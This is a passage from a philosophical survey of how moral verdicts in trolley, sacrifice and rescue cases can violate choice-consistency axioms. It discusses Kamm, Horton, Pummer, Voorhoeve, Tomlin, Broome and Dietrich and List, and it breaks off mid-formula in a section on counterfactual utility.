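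Pummer thinks that the man's own attitude provides a deeper explanation. He imagines the man saying that he doesn't want to be harmed, but if the bystander is going to harm him one way or the other, she should hurl him. The man has given what Pummer calls contrastive consent, which is consent to one thing rather than another, but he has not consented to being hurled. He can still complain that she harmed him, but not that she hurled him instead of turning the trolley. Since turning the trolley was permissible without his consent, his contrastive consent makes hurling him permissible too. But if a murder victim asks his killer to freeze him rather than burn him, freezing him is still wrong, because burning him was never permissible.

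Even on this explanation, what is permissible depends on the available options, because the man's consent matters only when the bystander can also turn the trolley. If she could not turn it, he could say exactly the same thing and she still would not be permitted to hurl him.

Graham replies that people don't talk like this and don't need to. If the man says nothing, but the bystander knows that he would rather be paralysed than killed, Graham sees no reason why it would be wrong to hurl him. It would be permissible even if the man were indifferent between the two. At most, he must not actively prefer death, and even that preference could not make it permissible for her to kill him if hurling him would only break his arm.

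Graham also disputes an assumption behind Pummer's account, that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. He imagines a trolley that is about to break someone's toe. Pressing either of two buttons is certain to save the toe. The first button has a minuscule chance of doing so by turning the trolley onto A and killing him, and the second has the same chance of doing so by hurling B at the trolley and paralysing him. If paralysing someone as a means were worse than killing someone as a side effect, a conscientious person would press the first button. Graham thinks she should obviously press the second. He suggests that we are permitted to save people through some causal mechanisms and not others, and that this has nothing to do with one kind of harm being worse.

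Pummer and Graham both accept that the bystander may hurl the man, though they disagree about why. The best reply to both starts from the option of doing nothing.

The man is safe unless the bystander chooses to endanger him, and she can leave him alone, as she had to when hurling him was the only way to save the five. It is strange that she should be permitted to hurl him just because she could also do something else that would be wrong.

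Opponents can restore contraction consistency by giving up either of the judgments behind the puzzle. If turning the trolley onto the man is never permissible, the bystander has no permissible killing to replace, and she must do nothing in both menus. If she should minimise harm, she must hurl him in both. The drawback of the first answer is that five people die whom most people think she may save, and that of the second is that she may use a man's body to stop a trolley.

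Kamm's principle is also narrow, because it applies only when the same person ends up better off. It does not support the usual verdicts on Unger's heavy skater, since the extra options in that case would kill other people and leave the skater unharmed.

### Both children or neither

In a different kind of case, an act becomes wrong because the agent could do more good with the same sacrifice. Parfit (1996) considers someone who could save a stranger's arm at great sacrifice to himself. He may either save it or do nothing. If he could save both arms with the same sacrifice, saving only one would be wrong, and Parfit calls it "perverse", though perhaps still heroic. Doing nothing would still be permissible. McMahan, in *The Ethics of Giving* (2018), traces the example to a 1982 paper by Parfit.

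Joe Horton turned it into the all-or-nothing problem in 2017. In Pummer's version, from *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), two children face a deadly threat. The agent can do nothing, sacrifice her own arms to save one child, or sacrifice them to save both.

S = {save neither, save one}, and C(S) = {save neither, save one}

T = {save neither, save one, save both}, and C(T) = {save neither, save both}

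Expansion consistency fails because saving neither and saving one are both permissible in S, but in T saving neither is still permissible and saving one is not. Contraction consistency holds, since everything permissible in T is also permissible in any smaller menu that includes it. The permissible options in T are also the maximal ones in Sen's sense, because saving both beats saving one, and nothing beats saving both or saving neither.

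The reasons for these verdicts concern what the agent can say to each child. If she saves neither, she can point to the loss of her arms. If she saves only one, she has no answer to the other child, because she has lost her arms anyway. (Whether the complaints of several people add up is a separate question, and limits on adding them can lead to other violations.)

One can avoid the violation by denying one of the verdicts. A utilitarian would say that the agent must save one child in S and both in T. This is consistent, but it requires her to give up her arms. Someone who thinks an act is permissible whenever it is good enough could allow all three options in T. But Muñoz objects in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* that the agent would then be allowed to leave a child to die for no reason.

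Horton himself worried about what the verdicts imply for a man who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. He found it plausible that a person ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. It follows that this man ought to save neither child rather than save one. If he acts on that conclusion, the child he was willing to save dies because he could also have saved the other, which he was never going to do.

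Horton argues that a person who is willing to make the sacrifice cannot use it as an excuse. This man ought to save both children, and if he won't, he ought to save one. Expansion consistency then holds for people who are willing, since they must save one child in S and both in T, but it still fails for people who are unwilling. Pummer raises two difficulties. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so Horton's view implies that nobody who does so ever goes beyond the call of duty. It also implies that if two people both keep their arms, one after agonising and the other without hesitation, only the first has done wrong.

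Pummer rejects Horton's principle instead. Suppose one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also saves a different child's foot. Pressing either button means an agonizing death for the agent. She may press neither, but pressing the first is wrong because the second saves more at no greater sacrifice to her. Under Horton's principle, if she is not going to save the foot, she ought to let the hundred children die, which Pummer finds absurd. He proposes a conditional permission to do the next best thing if she is not going to do the best. Likewise, a man who is not going to save both children may save one.

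In *Supererogation and conditional obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer (2021) base their account of such claims on the idea that conditionals restrict quantification, so an "if" narrows the options under consideration. In the terms used here, "if he is not going to save both" reduces T to S, where saving one child is permissible. Expansion consistency still fails, but the failure no longer gives anyone a reason to let the first child die.

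Muñoz explains the verdicts themselves with two scores for each option. Reasons count in favour of an act and can make it obligatory. Prerogatives, such as the prerogative to keep one's arms, can only justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. One option beats another if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons and prerogatives for the other combined. Muñoz gives these illustrative figures:

| | Save neither | Save one | Save both |
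|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Saving both beats saving one, because 10 is more than 5. Saving both does not beat saving neither, which has a combined score of 11, and saving one doesn't either. So in T, saving one is wrong and saving neither is permissible, even though there is more reason to save one than to save neither.

These scores do not depend on which options are available, so expansion consistency can fail in this way too, even though each act is judged by its own features. Contraction consistency cannot fail under this rule, because removing options never adds anything that could beat those that remain. Two fixed scores therefore cannot explain secondary permissibility, in which adding an option makes it permissible to hurl the man.

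They cannot explain every case of rescue that requires a sacrifice either. In another of Kamm's puzzles, the agent has promised to meet a friend at a café. She may break the promise in order to save someone by sacrificing her arms, and she may do nothing rather than make that sacrifice, but she may not do nothing rather than keep the promise. Muñoz combines this with Horton's case, so that the agent can keep the promise, do nothing, save one or save both. Keeping the promise beats doing nothing, saving both beats saving one, and every other pair is tied.

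Write r for an option's reasons and t for its reasons and prerogatives combined. The four verdicts would then require

r(promise) > t(nothing) ≥ r(both) > t(one) ≥ r(promise),

which is impossible, because r(promise) cannot be greater than itself. Muñoz concludes that at least one of the factors must be comparative, so that its weight depends on the alternative. The prospect of losing her arms can justify staying out of a collapsing building, but it can't justify standing around outside when she has promised to meet a friend for coffee.

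## Rescue choices that limit how claims are added together

A rescuer's choices can conflict with the axioms even when she has nothing to lose, uses nobody's body, and only has to decide whom to help.

Suppose a health service can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent some number of other young adults from becoming paraplegic. Many people think the service should prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them. But they think it should save the life if the alternative is to spare people a mild headache for a day, no matter how many people that would help. Philosophers call this combination of views limited aggregation, because it lets weaker claims add up to outweigh a stronger one in some cases but not in others.

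In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey in which 532 people answered both questions. About 64 per cent gave this pair of answers. Another 31 per cent would save the one life in both cases, and 4 per cent thought a large enough number could outweigh it in both. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve thinks the survey probably attracted people already interested in the question. He also points to Oregon, where in 1990 officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poor people, by cost-effectiveness and put tooth capping ahead of treatment for appendicitis. The public outrage at this proposal is consistent with limited aggregation, but equally consistent with a refusal to add claims together at all.

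### How a claim comes to count

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve explains both judgments with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It is an influential form of the relevance view, and Kamm and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon have defended similar ideas. The rescuer proceeds in five steps:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose well-being is at stake.
2. Treat claims as competing if she cannot satisfy them together.
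3. Measure the strength of each claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off he would be without it.
4. Discard any claim that is not strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
5. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims for each option, and choose the option with the largest total.

The fourth step requires a test of which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve imagines the person with the weaker claim choosing whether to help himself or the stranger with the strongest competing claim, while caring about himself as much as morality allows. If he could permissibly put himself first, his claim is relevant. For example, a man may use his own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic rather than to cure a stranger's fatal illness, so a claim to avoid paraplegia is relevant against a claim to be saved from death. A claim to avoid a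 headache is not, because he may not let the stranger die to avoid one.

The philosopher John Halstead objects that this test is ad hoc, designed to give the verdicts people already want. Voorhoeve replies that intuitive verdicts are part of the evidence for any moral principle, and that the test also has an independent rationale. When people are compared one at a time, the claims of a paraplegic and a dying man conflict because each could reasonably put himself first, but someone with a headache could not reasonably put himself ahead of a dying man.

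### One, ten or a hundred people

Now suppose the rescuer can reach only one of three groups. The group sizes come from Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), but the strengths of the claims are invented.

| Group | Each person faces | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one | Death | 50 | 50 |
| The ten | Serious injury | 10 | 100 |
| The hundred | Minor injury | 2 | 200 |

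Let a claim count if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. Serious injury then counts against death, and minor injury counts against serious injury, but minor injury does not count against death. When only two groups are in reach, the rescuer chooses as follows:

C({one, ten}) = {ten}

C({ten, hundred}) = {hundred}

C({one, hundred}) = {one}

The ten's claims outweigh the one's by 100 to 50, and the hundred's outweigh the ten's by 200 to 100. But the one takes priority over the hundred, because none of the hundred's claims count in that comparison. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the three groups can produce them.

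When all three groups are in reach, the hundred again compete with a dying person and their claims drop out. That leaves the ten against the one:

C({one, ten, hundred}) = {ten}

This violates contraction consistency. The rescuer should save the ten when she could save any of the three groups, but if the one can no longer be reached, she should save the hundred instead. Choosing a different group from the three would also violate the axiom, because each group loses to one of the others when only those two can be saved.

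With a small change in the numbers, the rescuer's choices violate expansion consistency. If the third group had fifty people instead of a hundred, it would tie with the ten at 100, and she would be permitted to save either group. But if she could also save the one, she would have to save the ten.

### A promise and a spare room

Critics including Halstead, Parfit and the philosopher Alastair Norcross regard this as a decisive objection. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) retells Norcross's version. A rescuer is on her way to the middle group when a boulder blocks the route to a dying person. She was never going to save him, but now she has to turn around and help the people with minor injuries. If she did not know whether his route was open, she would have a reason to find out, although she would let him die either way. It is also odd that respect for what he stands to lose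 should lead her to help a different group of strangers instead of him.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works like this too. He describes someone with a spare room whose government is asking for volunteers to house asylum seekers. Taking one in would be generous but not required, and she would rather live alone. Then an old friend asks to stay, and she once promised to return a similar favour. It would be wrong to break the promise just to live alone, but she may break it to house an asylum seeker. Since she must now share her home, she would rather do the greater good and take in an asylum seeker. If she had mislaid the friend's email, she ought to look for it, even though she would turn him down. On Voorhoeve's view, the dying person's claim matters in the same way, partly by ruling out some choices. It would be disrespectful to let him die to prevent minor injuries, but not to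 prevent many serious ones.

The analogy is not exact. Housing an asylum seeker was already permissible before the friend wrote, so his request leads to a violation of expansion consistency but not of contraction consistency. In the rescue case, saving the ten was wrong until the one came within reach. Voorhoeve therefore needs to add that once the hundred are ruled out, the rescuer should choose the best remaining option. This seems reasonable, and it makes her choices fit the model that Bossert and Suzumura used for the dinner guest. She ranks the options by their totals, with the hundred first, the ten second and the one last. A norm then forbids her to leave someone without help in order to help people whose claims are too weak to count against that person's. Together, the ranking and the norm produce all four of her choices.

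So the defence depends on the norm. The rescuer has a stronger defence than the dispatcher who flies south because of a decoy, since she can say what complaint the dying person would have. But she can still be manipulated. Whoever clears or blocks the road to him decides which of the other two groups she helps, even though he dies either way.

### Groups with mixed injuries

Tomlin finds such replies convincing but still rejects the relevance view because of cases where people in the same group have different injuries. The fourth step compares each claim with the strongest claim competing with it. In these cases, that could mean the strongest claim in the other group or the strongest claim in either group, and Tomlin thinks both readings lead to absurd results.

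One rule counts a claim only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim in the other group. For example, six people facing serious injury, whose claims total 60, outweigh one dying person. Ten people facing minor injuries then join the dying person, and a billion people facing the same minor injuries join the six. The ten count because the worst injury in the other group is a serious one, and they raise their group's total to 70. The billion do not count because they compete with a death. The rescuer must therefore switch to the dying person's group, even though far more people joined the other group. Tomlin objects that equal claims should carry equal weight in the decision.

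Suppose instead that the strongest claim anywhere sets the standard for which claims count. A lifeboat crew is heading for the hundred people with minor injuries, whose combined claims outweigh those of the ten with serious injuries. The crew then learns that someone in the larger party is dying. Minor injuries no longer count, so that party's total falls from 200 to 50, and the crew has to turn round and save the ten. This violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth saving.

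Contraction consistency does not apply to either case, since the rescuer always has two options and only the membership of the groups changes. The appeal to respect doesn't help either, because it is hard to see how the crew respects a dying man by turning away from him when they could save him along with a hundred others. Tomlin tries two more complicated readings, finds that each violates the Principle of Addition in some cases, and fears that no reading can satisfy both of his principles.

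He also doubts that the view applies to most health budgets. A hospital with a million dollars might have two patients who each need a $500,000 operation and a billion who each need a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. It could treat any two of these people together, so by the second step no two claims compete. If claims instead competed whenever the budget could not cover them all, one dying patient whom the hospital can save cheaply, and will save, would disqualify every minor claim. The rest of the money might then go on very expensive treatments for a few serious injuries.

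### Combined choices and successive choices

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) presents a dilemma for every form of limited aggregation. According to Hart's summary in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024), some of these views let a losing group become the winner when both groups gain claims, even though the losing group gains fewer and weaker ones. On the other views, two groups that each lose to a rival can win when they are combined and their rivals are combined too. Tomlin's case of the billion is close to the first result.

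The figures above illustrate the second result. The rescuer would save one dying person over a billion people with minor injuries, and a hundred people with minor injuries over ten with serious ones. Suppose the two groups she would save are in one boat and the two she would leave are in another. If the death disqualifies all the minor injuries, the ten serious injuries outweigh the death by 100 to 50, and she must save the people in the second boat.

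Hart calls Horton's dilemma the biggest problem for limited aggregation but denies that it is fatal. He offers a solution meant to work on any account of what makes a claim relevant. Anyone who accepts the second result must deny that two choices that are right separately are also right together. That is easier to accept if a death changes whose claims matter, but it is hard to explain to the people in the first boat, because the rescuer would have saved them all if she had faced the two choices separately.

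Horton later developed an argument from risk and repeated decisions. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) shows that the difficulty arises even without risk, because limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about choice over time. The cycle illustrates this kind of conflict. A rescuer heading for the one gets a chance to save the ten instead and takes it. Once the one is beyond help, she gets a chance to save the hundred instead of the ten and takes that too. Each switch was right when she made it, but she ends up treating minor injuries after passing by a person whose life she could have saved. Wu rejects the principles about choice over time, partly because they conflict with intuitions about prerogatives and cyclical preferences. This means accepting that a series of correct choices can lead somewhere the rescuer could not permissibly have gone directly. Tomlin mentions another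 possibility for health policy, applying the test of relevance to a whole sequence of decisions, so that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death even if no single ailment is.

### Local relevance and fixed thresholds

The philosopher Victor Tadros proposed a view he calls local relevance, on which a claim can be irrelevant to one comparison and still count in another. The rescuer starts with the strongest claim and asks whether the other side has enough relevant claims to match it. If it doesn't, she satisfies the strongest claim; otherwise she sets the matched claims aside and repeats the test with the next strongest claim. Van Gils, who examined the idea with Tomlin in *Relevance Rides Again?*, calls a more precise version sequential claims-matching.

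This keeps the lifeboat on course towards the dying man and the hundred people with minor injuries. Five of the ten serious injuries match the death, 50 to 50, and twenty-five of the minor injuries match the other five serious ones. That leaves seventy-five minor injuries unmatched.

But if weaker claims count again once the stronger ones have cancelled out, then, as Tomlin points out, one person's mild headache could decide which side to save when hundreds of thousands of lives are at stake. There may also be several ways to match the claims, with different results. Horton's combined boats remain a problem, because matching leaves seventy-five minor injuries in one boat and a billion in the other, so the people who lose the separate choices still win the combined one. Local relevance also leaves the pairwise verdicts on the one, the ten and the hundred unchanged, so it cannot restore contraction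 consistency.

Liao and Lim do restore it by replacing the comparison between claims with a fixed threshold. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb or even a finger are above the threshold, because they affect capacities that people need for a good life. Liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it. Claims above the threshold all count against each other, and claims below it never count against those above it. If the hundred's injuries are below the threshold, the rescuer ranks the ten first, the one second and the hundred last. If they are above it, she ranks the hundred first, the ten second and the one last. Either way, she has a single ranking and satisfies both consistency conditions.

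The drawbacks of this view appear near the threshold. Suppose a one-inch cut is just above it and a 0.9-inch cut is just below. The rescuer must then prevent one longer cut rather than any number of shorter ones, yet enough longer cuts would outweigh a death. Liao and Lim accept both results. They reply that if the longer cut is above the threshold, it must threaten some basic bodily function, so the two injuries differ in kind. They also prefer a version of their view on which nobody has a duty to prevent harms below the threshold, even if they could do so by waving a wand. Many people will find this too lenient.

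Anyone who wants a transitive ranking and the common verdict on headaches must accept a break of this sort. Harms can be arranged in a series from death to a mild headache, each slightly milder than the one before, like Temkin's series from torture to mosquito bites. If enough cases of each harm outweigh any given number of cases of the one before it, then by transitivity enough headaches outweigh a death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but keeps transitivity must say that, at some step, no number of cases of the milder harm could outweigh a certain number of cases of the worse one. The relevance view avoids the break by giving up the transitive ranking.

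### Always adding and never adding

A full aggregator always follows the totals. She saves the hundred if she can, then the ten, then the one. She has one ranking, gives equal claims equal weight, and never turns a boat round because it contains a dying man. But she must give up the judgment that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Norcross accepts this, as Schönherr notes. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off raises the number of headaches required, but some number is still enough. Tomlin regards this as a serious drawback, though he thinks we must either accept it or find a new form of limited aggregation. The drawback is smaller than it may seem, because a full aggregator about rescue can still hold that it is wrong to kill someone to prevent headaches.

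Someone who refuses to add claims together might instead always satisfy the strongest claim. She ranks saving the one first, the ten second and the hundred last, so her choices from these menus are consistent too. But she would let a billion people become paralysed to save one life. Tomlin finds this position the least plausible of all.

John Taurek goes further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), arguing that we should not choose whom to save by counting people, even when everyone faces the same loss. In his main example, a drug can save either one man who needs the whole supply or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek does not think that five deaths add up to a greater loss, since no one person suffers all five, and he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He observes that people who favour the five say "other things being equal" and allow that special facts about the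 individuals could change their answer, but he denies that the number alone is a reason. On his view, the one man does not lose out because of a combined loss that nobody experiences, but a rescuer also need not prefer saving a million people to saving one. Scanlon objects, in a passage that Tomlin quotes, that a rule which does not require saving the larger group fails to give each person's claim "the same moral force".

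Refusing to add claims together can also lead to inconsistency. On Taurek's view, a rescuer may save the man or save the five. Suppose she could also save the five and a sixth person with the same supply of the drug. Saving only the five now seems wrong, because it leaves the sixth to die for no reason. But if numbers do not count, saving the one man is still permissible, so expansion consistency fails, as it did with the two children. To avoid this, someone who shares Taurek's view would have to allow the rescuer to abandon the sixth person for no reason, or say that the chance to save a sixth makes it wrong to save the one man, which would make numbers count.

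## Saving the axioms by describing options more fully

The dinner guest who leaves the last apple violates contraction consistency only if taking an apple is the same option whether or not another one remains. If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when others remain" are different options, she doesn't reject an option from one menu that she takes from the other, so her choices don't violate the axiom. Sen acknowledged that one could describe the case this way.

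The philosopher John Broome developed this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Filipović (2024) retells Broome's main example in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle. But if staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, he has a transitive ranking: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward.

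Broome saw that this method could be used to excuse any preferences, so he restricted it. Under his principle, two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that could give someone rational grounds for preferring one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier. In an alternative version, people may distinguish outcomes however they like, but must be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. Broome regards the two versions as essentially equivalent. He thinks a fact can be a justifier if it changes how good an outcome is.

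### The trolley puzzle with five options

Applying Broome's principle to Kamm's puzzle starts with finding a difference between hurling the sixth man when the bystander could turn the trolley onto him and hurling him when the bystander could not. In both cases, the same five people survive and the same man is paralysed. But when turning the trolley is possible, the bystander could permissibly have killed the man that way instead, and hurling him spares him from being killed.

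Kamm and Pummer give reasons to think that this difference is a justifier. If they are right, hurling splits into two options, and one can rank below doing nothing while the other ties with it.

Turning also has to be split into two options, because it ties with doing nothing on one menu and ranks below it on another. This split is easier to justify, since killing someone is worse when paralysing him would have saved the same people.

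| Acts available | Redescribed options | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, hurl | Do nothing, hurl a man who was safe | Do nothing |
| Do nothing, turn | Do nothing, turn as the only way to save the five | Both |
| Do nothing, turn, hurl | Do nothing, turn needlessly, hurl as the lesser harm | Do nothing, hurl as the lesser harm |
| Turn, hurl | Turn needlessly, hurl as the lesser harm | Hurl as the lesser harm |

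A single ranking now produces all these verdicts, so the bystander satisfies both consistency conditions. Three options tie at the top: doing nothing, turning as the only way, and hurling as the lesser harm. The other two options rank below them.

A utilitarian would stop at the second step, because the same people live and the same man suffers the same injury. On this view, hurling him is a single option and the bystander is inconsistent. Whether she violates the axioms therefore depends on who is right about the ethics of hurling him. The dispatcher who changes course because of the decoy boat is still inconsistent under the principle, since the decoy is not a justifier.

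Redescription also leaves fewer ways to test the axioms. Under the original descriptions, each of the three pairs of acts appears on two of the menus above, so a verdict on one menu can conflict with a verdict on another. After the split, the only pair that appears on more than one menu is needless turning and hurling as the lesser harm. The two versions of hurling can never be on the same menu, so no choice could show which of them the bystander prefers.

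### Turning duties into outcomes

Some philosophers use a related method, called consequentialising, to express a whole moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. According to Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore, every moral theory, or at least every plausible one, gives the same verdicts as some theory that requires people to bring about the best outcome. For this to work, the description of an outcome must include more than who lives and who dies.

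*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but will spare nine of them if a passer-by called Jim kills one. Someone who thinks Jim must refuse can describe the outcomes as "one death, by Jim's hand" and "ten deaths, by the captain's hand", and rank the second higher for Jim. If the captain were choosing, the same ten deaths would be killings by the chooser and would be impermissible. The ranking therefore depends on who is choosing. Dreier and Portmore count a theory with such a ranking as consequentialist, while Dietrich and List do not.

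Campbell Brown argues that the method has limits. If outcomes keep their original descriptions, a theory's verdicts can select the top-ranked options in an ordering only if they satisfy formal conditions like those in the representation result. An absolute ban on killing can satisfy them, but the verdicts on the two children who need saving cannot, because whether saving one child is permissible depends on whether the agent could save both. One can still consequentialise these verdicts by including the available options in the description of each outcome, but Dietrich and List point out that a ranking built from the whole context only restates the theory's verdicts.

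Even a successful translation may explain little. Portmore himself insists that two theories can give the same verdicts but different accounts of what makes acts right. If someone constructs Jim's ranking from the verdict that he must not kill, the ranking cannot be a reason for that verdict.

### Letting the menu change what matters

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, leave the options as they are and include the context in the chooser's reasons. An option's properties may be intrinsic, such as how many people it saves, or relational, such as being the most harmful option available. There are also properties of the context alone, such as the presence of a third boat. For each context K, a function N determines which properties matter. N(x, K) is then the set of relevant properties that option x has in that context. A fixed relation compares these sets,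 and in the moral version of the model,

R(K) = {x in K : N(x, K) ranks at least as high as N(y, K) for every y in K},

where R(K) is the set of permissible options.

Context can affect a choice in two ways. In Dietrich and List's examples, Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. The same properties always matter to her, but one of them is relational, since whether a fruit is the last of its kind depends on what else is in the basket. Weak-willed William is just as polite until someone adds a chocolate-covered pear, whose smell makes him stop caring about politeness. For him, the context changes which properties matter. Dietrich and List suggest that dependence like Pauline's is often sophisticated and dependence like William's is often irrational, though they do not claim this is always so.

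In their 2017 paper, Dietrich and List apply the model to a case from Voorhoeve. A planner can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. They assign these options welfare totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. When the options are compared two at a time, the considerable impairments outweigh the terminal illness and the slight impairments outweigh the considerable ones, but the terminal illness takes priority over the slight impairments. This is the same cycle as with the one, the ten and the hundred.

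They then add a relational property, disrespect. An option is disrespectful if, compared with some available alternative, it costs someone far more than the alternative would cost anyone. Preventing the slight impairments has this property only when the planner could cure the terminal illness instead. The sets of properties rank as follows:

15,000 > 10,000 > 5,000 > 15,000 with disrespect > 10,000 with disrespect > 5,000 with disrespect.

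This ranking is transitive and yields all three pairwise verdicts. If all three options are available, the planner should prevent the considerable impairments.

Broome would count preventing the slight impairments as two different options, whereas Dietrich and List treat it as one option that has an extra property on some menus. They can therefore still say, in the ordinary sense, that the bystander does the same thing to the same man in both trolley cases. They also concede that choices among the original options violate the axioms, and they explain the reasons behind those choices.

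The model does not show which reasons a person actually has. The dispatcher might fly south because the decoy makes her think about children, as the smell of chocolate affects William, or because she sincerely believes that the third boat changes what she owes the people in the other two. The philosopher Schwarz raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. We could predict the same choice by assuming she cares only about the colour of the cup. Dietrich and List accept that several explanations may fit the same choices, and suggest deciding between them by considering what people say about their reasons, evidence from brain responses, and simplicity.

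### Descriptions that excuse anything

Unrestricted redescription can make any pattern of choices consistent. Take the rescuer who would save Ann over Ben, Ben over Carl and Carl over Ann. A general scheme that Filipović sets out treats "saving Ann when the alternative is Ben" and "saving Ann when the alternative is Carl" as different outcomes. The rescuer can then rank saving Ann when the alternative is Ben highest, followed by saving Ben, saving Carl, and saving Ann when the alternative is Carl. This removes the cycle whether or not he had any reason for his choices.

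Dietrich and List's 2016 paper gives the general argument. If we label each option with the menu on which it appears, no labelled option appears on two menus. We can then score every chosen option 1 and every rejected option 0, so that the person always maximises her score. This works for any behaviour, so satisfying the axioms under these descriptions is trivial.

Dietrich and List's own model has the same weakness if it admits properties such as "being this option on this menu". They reply that every scientific theory relies on auxiliary assumptions. When Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's predictions, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier postulated an extra planet, Vulcan, to explain the difference. A defender of the axioms who invents a new option after every violation does something similar. The theory is testable only if one decides in advance what counts as a different option.

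### Who decides what is relevant

Broome's restriction prevents this, but applying it requires judgments about value. Filipović changes Maurice's story to show how hard these can be. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a justifier. That depends on whether it makes the outcome worse in a way that matters, which in turn depends on whether Maurice is right to care about it. If any bad feeling is enough, an investor who wants only high returns but hates buying Fiat shares when Volkswagen shares are also available could use the same excuse.

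Dreier hoped to avoid such judgments by asking what the chooser herself cares about. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains that Dreier tests this with preferences between options that nobody could choose between. For example, Maurice can consider whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home after turning down Rome. If he does not care how his options relate to each other, his cyclic preferences are irrational. In the trolley puzzle, one could ask the bystander whether throwing a man who was safe seems worse to her than throwing one she could otherwise have killed.

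Mamou objects that the test can miss the difference that matters. Mauricette has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice, but only because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking her to compare two kinds of staying at home would not reveal this reason, because the difference lies in what Rome is like for her. Dreier could compare every version of every option, but people would then need many more preferences about impossible choices to count as rational.

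Dreier's test has a further drawback for moral choices. A dispatcher who really cared whether a smaller boat was nearby would pass it. She would be consistent by her own standards, but the five adults would still drown for no good reason.

In Mamou's view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the chooser, so we cannot use the theory to judge whether the description is legitimate. Filipović recommends that we stop refining descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains. Transitivity might apply to investors, for example, but not to rescuers. But we would still have to judge whether an unchosen option can matter morally to a rescuer in order to decide whether rescue is an exception.

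### A factory that depends on a better factory

The philosophers Tina Rulli and Alex Worsnip argue that the descriptions needed to save IIA from the hardest cases prevent it from serving its purpose. In their example, Sarah could open a factory with low standards, one with high standards, or none. She thinks opening the low-standards factory is permissible if the only alternative is to open none. If the high-standards factory is also an option, she thinks opening the low-standards one would be wrong, but opening none would still be permissible.

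If she does not want to open the high-standards factory, she opens the low-standards one when it is the only factory possible, and opens neither when both are possible. Her moral verdicts violate expansion consistency, as the verdicts on the two children do. Her choices also violate contraction consistency, because she chooses to open no factory when she has three options but not when she has two.

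IIA requires that the availability of further options not matter. One could save it by saying that opening the low-standards factory becomes a different option when a better factory is possible. But if availability alone can turn one option into another, IIA no longer applies to anything.

Alternatively, one could distinguish opening the factory permissibly from opening it wrongly. Sarah's options would then depend on her moral beliefs. If her colleague Hasan thinks the low-standards factory is permissible whether or not a high-standards one is also an option, he and Sarah face different options, and it is hard to say whether their preferences agree. Disagreements about ordinary facts are easier to handle. If two people disagree about whether a vase is genuine Ming, each can say what they would prefer if it were. Sarah cannot say what she would prefer if the low-standards factory were permissible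 alongside a high-standards one, because she thinks that is impossible. Describing the options this way also implies the controversial view that Sarah and Hasan are both motivated simply by wanting to do whatever is permissible.

The objection about availability has less force against Broome, who would treat the option as two different options only if the better factory gave Sarah a reason to change her mind. But his principle turns IIA into a ban on changing one's preferences without a good reason. Rulli and Worsnip reject that formulation because a person can fail to respond to reasons without being incoherent. If they are right, Broome's principle can show at most that the dispatcher has responded badly to her reasons.

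### Outcomes that never happen

A choice can depend on what would have happened under another option without depending on the menu. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies decision-makers who care about such unrealised outcomes. One example is a physician who thinks it worse to cause a death with an experimental drug than to fail to prevent one.

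Suppose that, among 100 patients, the drug would save 12 who would die on the standard treatment and kill 8 who would otherwise survive, leaving 4 more patients alive. A physician who gives double weight to deaths she causes would still refuse to use it, because she would count the 8 deaths as 16, which is more than the 12 lives saved. If the drug saved 4 patients and killed none, she would use it, although the death rate would fall by the same amount.

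Write Y(d) for the outcome under treatment d. Her counterfactual utility, u(d; Y(0), Y(1), …), depends on what she does and on the outcome of every treatment. With more than two treatments, everything turns on which unrealised outcomes she considers. She could keep a fixed list and compare each treatment with everything on it, including treatments that are out of stock. Each treatment then has a fixed expected score,

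V(d) = E[u(d; Y(0), …, Y(K − 1))],

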